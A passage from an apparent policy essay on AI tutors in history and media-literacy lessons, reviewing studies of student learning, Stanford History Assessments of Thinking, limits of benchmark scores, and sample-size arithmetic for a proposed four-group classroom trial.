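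A teacher's bad decision about what is settled affects one classroom, but a developer's affects every school that uses its model. The same model may even give different answers in different languages, as Lin and Blachez's comparison of Mandarin and English suggests. Letting each school decide isn't safe either, because developers train tutors to follow a teacher's instructions, and a teacher could tell the tutor to present Holocaust denial as one side of a debate.

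Developers could reasonably keep a short list of conclusions that no school can switch off, limited to facts on which the relevant experts are close to unanimous. They would publish the list with the experts' reasons so that teachers and parents could challenge it. Schools would decide everything else, including which open questions to discuss and whether the tutor may ever share a view. Even a short list gives a private company some power over what an elected school board can teach, which is the best reason to keep it short. If a school's instructions conflict with the list, the software should reject them while an administrator is setting up the lesson, so that an adult has to deal with the disagreement before any student sees the tutor.

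## How to test whether students learned

Even a tutor that states the right conclusions at the right time may not teach students to reach their own. Several schools and universities have tried AI in history and media literacy lessons, and most report encouraging results, but none of their reports clearly shows what students could do afterwards without the AI.

### What teachers have tried

*AI Chatbots to Support Disciplinary Literacy in Social Studies* (Gomes, Junco and colleagues, 2026) describes an assignment called Desafío Chatbot ("chatbot challenge"). Forty-one middle school students in Illinois, taught mainly in Spanish, programmed a chatbot to play a historical figure and then interviewed it. The sixth-graders worked on Hammurabi, the Babylonian king, and the seventh-graders on American founders such as George Washington. Each student filled in a planning sheet, wrote at least five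 questions, asked the chatbot at least three of them, considered what evidence might support or contradict its replies, and wrote a reflection.

The researchers looked for signs of sourcing, corroboration and contextualization in this work and found some. One student asked the teacher whether Washington really spoke Spanish and how to know it was him. Another doubted a claim about Hammurabi that hadn't come up in class. But the students had model questions and sentence starters, and some of their best questions followed the models. They never did a similar task without this support, and the study had no comparison class. Gomes and colleagues don't claim that the students' skills grew or lasted.

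Two other studies did give tests. *Pemanfaatan Artificial Intelligence (AI) dalam Pembelajaran Sejarah untuk Meningkatkan Berpikir Kritis Mahasiswa* (Selfisina and Matitaputty, 2025) compared two groups of 30 history education students at an Indonesian university. For eight weeks, one group had lessons with AI, including prompts for analyzing sources, and the other had ordinary lectures. *Effects of Generative AI-Assisted Media Literacy Instruction on Learning Achievement* (Lin, Chang and Lin, 2026) studied 56 fifth- and sixth-graders in Taiwan. In a two-hour session, half checked news stories by asking Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, and the other half used a fact-checking website and Google.

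| Average score out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, lessons with AI | 62.4 | 81.2 |
| Indonesia, lectures | 62.0 | 70.4 |
| Taiwan, Copilot | 55.0 | 87.5 |
| Taiwan, fact-checking site and Google | 61.4 | 65.4 |

Neither team reports whether students could use AI during the final test that measured these gains. If the Taiwanese pupils still had Copilot open, their score of 87.5 largely reflects Copilot's work.

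The Taiwanese test also had only ten true-or-false items, and the pupils took the same test before and after the lesson. Seven of the ten stories were fake, so a pupil who called everything fake would have scored 70, more than the group with the fact-checking site averaged after its lesson. A class could therefore improve on this test just by becoming more suspicious.

Selfisina and Matitaputty's Indonesian test had 25 multiple-choice questions and five short essays. They write that students improved at sourcing, corroboration and contextualization, but the paper gives only a total score for critical thinking. They report an effect of 0.85 standard deviations, while their averages imply about 1.5, and they don't explain the difference. The AI group also had exercises in analyzing sources, which may have helped more than the AI did.

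A wider search turns up little more. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in History Learning* (Mahmudi, Manurung and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten peer-reviewed articles, selected from 312 records in three databases. (It doesn't include the three studies above because one is in Indonesian and the other two appeared after the search ended.) The ten include a paper on museum apps, an analysis of pupils' conversations with ChatGPT, an account of designing a French Revolution simulation, and a conceptual paper without students. Going by the review's summaries, only one article reports that students' analytical skills improved, and none of the summaries mentions a test taken without AI. These ten articles are not enough to support the review's conclusion that AI significantly improves the quality of learning.

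National History Day, an American contest in which students research a topic and present a project, has restricted generative AI without waiting for better evidence. Contestants could use it to brainstorm topics and find sources until the end of September 2026, but according to National History Day's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for NHD Projects*, they now risk disqualification for either. The organizers will consider exceptions for students with disabilities and English learners. The organizers' main reason for the ban is that even an accurate chatbot does the thinking for the student. Schwartz (2026), in *In Social Studies, Does AI Shortcut Historical Thinking?*, asks whether AI could deepen such thinking instead. The ban can't answer that question because, with or without it, a judge who sees only the finished project can't tell what the student could do alone.

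### What a good measure needs

Students have to take a test of evidential reasoning without help, and telling them to close the chatbot isn't enough. Google may put an AI summary above its search results, so a student who is reading laterally can get a verdict without asking for one. Whoever runs the test has to turn the summaries off and have someone in the room to watch for phones.

The test has to use documents that students haven't discussed with the tutor. A student who has discussed John Smith's two books can repeat that "I.H. cut stuff" without having learned to read prefaces. Given a new document about a shipwreck or a strike, the student has to think to ask who published it. As in the lateral reading lessons, some of the sources should be trustworthy.

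The most important test should come weeks after the last lesson. Right after a lesson, students still remember the tutor's prompts and may be trying harder because the tool is new. Lin and colleagues cite research in which the early benefits of a new technology often faded within two to six weeks, and they warn that novelty may partly explain their own results. Even the ten-day gap in the Althea experiment was short by this standard.

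Finally, students have to give their reasons, because a true-or-false item gives a lucky guess and a careful check the same mark.

### The Stanford group's tasks

The Stanford History Education Group has spent years writing tasks that show students' reasoning and are quick to mark. Breakstone explains in *History Assessments of Thinking* that teachers had few good options, because multiple-choice tests showed almost nothing about how students think and essays on a set of documents took too long to read. The group's tasks, known as HATs, ask students to write a sentence or two about a historical source.

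In one test, students see J.L.G. Ferris's painting of the first Thanksgiving, with its publication date, 1932. They have to agree or disagree that it helps historians understand relations between the Wampanoag and the Pilgrim settlers in 1621, and briefly explain why. A student who answers well points out that Ferris could not have witnessed the event, because the painting was published 311 years later. A student who agrees because the picture shows everyone sharing food has not considered the source.

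Another task tests contextualization. Students see a poster for a 1936 play celebrating John Brown, who tried to start a slave revolt in Virginia in 1859. They write down when the play was written, choose from four true facts the two that might explain why the playwrights wrote it, and finish a sentence justifying each choice. Two of the facts concern Virginia around the time of the Civil War. The others are that one of the playwrights belonged to the Communist Party, which protested against lynching in the 1930s, and that Hitler had enacted racist policies after taking power in 1933. A student who picks Virginia's large enslaved population has explained Brown's actions but not why the playwrights wrote about him. Teachers told Breakstone that many students copy down "1936" correctly and never think about what it means.

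The tasks include unfinished sentences so that weak writers can still show good reasoning. The group tested the tasks on thousands of students and revised them, because even careful prompts rarely worked as expected at first.

Tasks that test whether students can weigh evidence are hard. When researchers gave similar tasks to 127 students at state universities, only one of the 78 freshmen and sophomores who did the Thanksgiving task explained why the gap in time mattered, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Only 20 percent of the juniors and seniors did well on it. Augustana College's history department got similar results when it tested its own majors on sourcing, according to a conference summary from the American Historical Association (2019). If nearly everyone fails a task both before and after a course, the task can't detect a small improvement, so a test needs easier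 tasks as well.

Researchers can check whether tasks measure what they are supposed to by having students think aloud while they answer. *Cognitive Validity* (2017) did this with 27 accomplished high school students and multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American government's national exam. The exam's designers meant these questions to test historical analysis, but Mark Smith's *Assessments of historical thinking* (2014) reports that students instead recalled facts, relied on general reading comprehension or used test-taking tricks.

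Written answers to History Assessments of Thinking (HATs) were a better guide to how well students could think historically than multiple-choice answers to the same tasks. In *History Assessments of Thinking*, Smith, Breakstone and Wineburg (2018) had 26 high school students think aloud while doing eight HATs and multiple-choice versions of them. Both versions prompted some historical thinking, but the multiple-choice versions led to more irrelevant reasoning. The samples are small and the researchers were evaluating their own tasks, but the result is plausible, because a student who has to write a reason can't find it by eliminating wrong answers.

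The group developed a second set of tasks for online sources and, by 2016, had collected 7,804 responses from students at schools in Los Angeles and suburban Minneapolis and at six universities (Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluating Information*). Some of the tasks were on paper. In one, described in AFT's *The Challenge That's Bigger Than Fake News*, high school students compared screenshots of two articles about climate change, a news story and a post that an oil company had paid for, and explained which was more reliable. A screenshot can show whether students notice the words "sponsored content", but students can't read laterally on paper. *Measuring what matters* similarly criticizes older measures for revealing too little about how students evaluate live websites. The Stanford History Education Group's national survey therefore gave students a live internet connection.

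Both sets of tasks have a limitation that better wording won't fix. Asking students whether a source is reliable reminds them to doubt it, and they get no such reminder when they are scrolling at home.

### Why students' impressions mislead

Asking students whether the tutor helped is much easier than testing them, but a survey can show progress that a test does not. In the four-week study of news headlines by Rani and colleagues, about a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes, MIT News reports, while unaided accuracy fell by 15 points. The fall is an average for the whole group, so some of that quarter may have been right about themselves.

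The mistake is easy to make because a clear conversation, like a clear solution, feels like understanding. The Taiwanese pupils rated Copilot 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, so they will probably use it again. Ratings are worth collecting to predict use, and they can help identify tutors that students find humiliating or dull.

### Why benchmark scores are not learning

Developers often report a tutor's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tutoring situations in which people or another AI model grade the tutor's replies. The score measures only the tutor's behavior, so a well-judged question earns full marks even if a real student would have typed "idk" and stopped working.

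Good marks and learning can come apart. Educators liked Google's LearnLM, but a later version barely helped Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' simulated students.

Benchmarks are useful for ruling tutors out. A school shouldn't try a tutor on children if it invents quotations or gives away the conclusion in half its test conversations. Among the tutors that pass, a higher score is weak evidence of better teaching.

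An AI judge can also mark the students' own answers, which is closer to measuring learning. However, Mahmudi and colleagues conclude from earlier research that automated marking agrees substantially with human markers on open-ended history answers but is limited at assessing sourcing, contextualization and the weighing of evidence. In a comparison of tutors, students who have spent weeks talking to a chatbot may also start to write like one, and a judge model may give them higher marks for the style.

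### A trial that would answer the question

Nobody has yet compared the main ways of using AI in evidence lessons with one another and with good teaching. A trial could make this comparison with four groups that work on the same questions in one lesson a week for six weeks.

| Group | What students do | What a comparison with the guiding tutor would show |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-giving chatbot | Ask about a claim and get a verdict with evidence and links | Whether it matters that students judge first |
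| Guiding tutor | Give a judgment and a reason, then get feedback and hints that fade | – |
| Teacher-led lesson | Watch a teacher model the skill, then practice with coaching and no AI | Whether the tutor can match a trained teacher |
| Ordinary search | Research the question in a browser without AI summaries or instruction | Whether the tutor adds anything to practice alone |

The two chatbots should run on the same model and use the same documents, so that they differ only in how they teach. The researchers would assign whole classes to groups at random, with all four groups in every school. Otherwise a school with keen teachers or well-read students could make one method look better than it is.

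The teacher-led group needs teachers who know how to teach students to weigh evidence, because a comparison with untrained teachers would make the tutor look more effective than it is. Breakstone interviewed 18 social studies teachers and found that those with training and experience in teaching inquiry were better at interpreting students' answers and planning what to do next. Teaching experience alone didn't help much, and neither did knowing a lot of history.

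Every student would take a test before the first lesson, another just after the last, and a third eight weeks later. The researchers would announce in advance that the third test decides the result. It might have four short written tasks in the style of HATs and two online tasks, with software recording which pages students open. The tasks should be new because some classes will have used existing HATs, more than 150 of which are free online, according to TeachersFirst's *History Assessments*. The researchers would also need to give several versions of the test, in different orders for different classes, so that they don't mistake an easier version for learning.

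A few weeks after the tutoring, a science teacher could set an ordinary question with three links, one of them to a page paid for by a company with a stake in the answer. The instructions wouldn't mention reliability, so the task would show what students do without a reminder. The software would record whether they looked up who was behind the page. Parents would have to agree to the task beforehand.

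Trained people who don't know which group a student was in should mark the answers. If 7,300 students each write six answers, there are 43,800 answers per test, which would take 730 hours to mark at a minute each. This is expensive but possible, and an AI judge could do some of the marking if its marks agreed with the human markers' on each skill and in each group.

### How many classes

The trial has to be that large because the likely effects are small and students in the same class resemble one another.

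Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. This is close to the gains from the AI tutor in Fischer and colleagues' experiment (0.23) and from the emails in Chile (0.22). They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, which gives the number 1.96 in the formula below, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which gives 0.84. If they could assign students one at a time, each group would need

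2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 students.

Whole classes make this harder. Twenty-five students who share a teacher have more similar scores than 25 strangers would, so each additional student in a class adds less information. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of all the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15, the number of students has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

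1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6.

Each group needs about 1,803 students (392 × 4.6). At 25 students per class, that is 72.1 classes, which rounds up to 73. Four groups need 292 classes and 7,300 students.

The 0.15 figure is an assumption, and the number of classes per group depends heavily on it. This table gives that number for other values.

| Difference to detect | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.15 | Correlation 0.25 |
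|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 35 | 73 | 110 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 16 | 33 | 49 |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 9 | 19 | 28 |

Bigger classes would hardly help, because a group would still need 66 classes with 50 students in each. For the same reason, a few absences per class on the last test would do little harm, but losing whole classes would do serious harm.

Lin and colleagues analyzed the 28 Taiwanese pupils in each group as if they were independent. But each group came from two classes of about 14, so by this arithmetic it provided about as much information as nine or ten independent pupils.

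The first test can save a lot of money. If students' scores on it account for half of the variation in their later scores, both within and between classes, the researchers need only 37 classes per group, or 3,700 students in all. That is about the size of the Stanford group's national survey.

With four groups, the researchers also have to guard against false positives from making several comparisons. They could use a stricter cutoff for each of the three comparisons with the guiding tutor, but that would raise the number of classes needed per group from 73 to 97. They would need fewer classes if they fixed the order of the comparisons in advance and stopped at the first one that showed no significant difference. The comparison with ordinary search should probably come first, because a tutor that can't beat unguided practice isn't worth buying, even if it beats a chatbot that hands out verdicts.

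A smaller trial could compare just the two chatbots by assigning students at random within each class. Their shared teacher would then affect both groups equally, and about 400 students per group would be enough. But students sitting side by side would see each other's screens, and the trial couldn't show whether either chatbot is better than a teacher.

The full trial would be informative even if the guiding tutor were no better than the alternatives. If average scores were identical with 73 classes per group, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction. None of the studies of AI in history or media literacy classes comes close to that precision.
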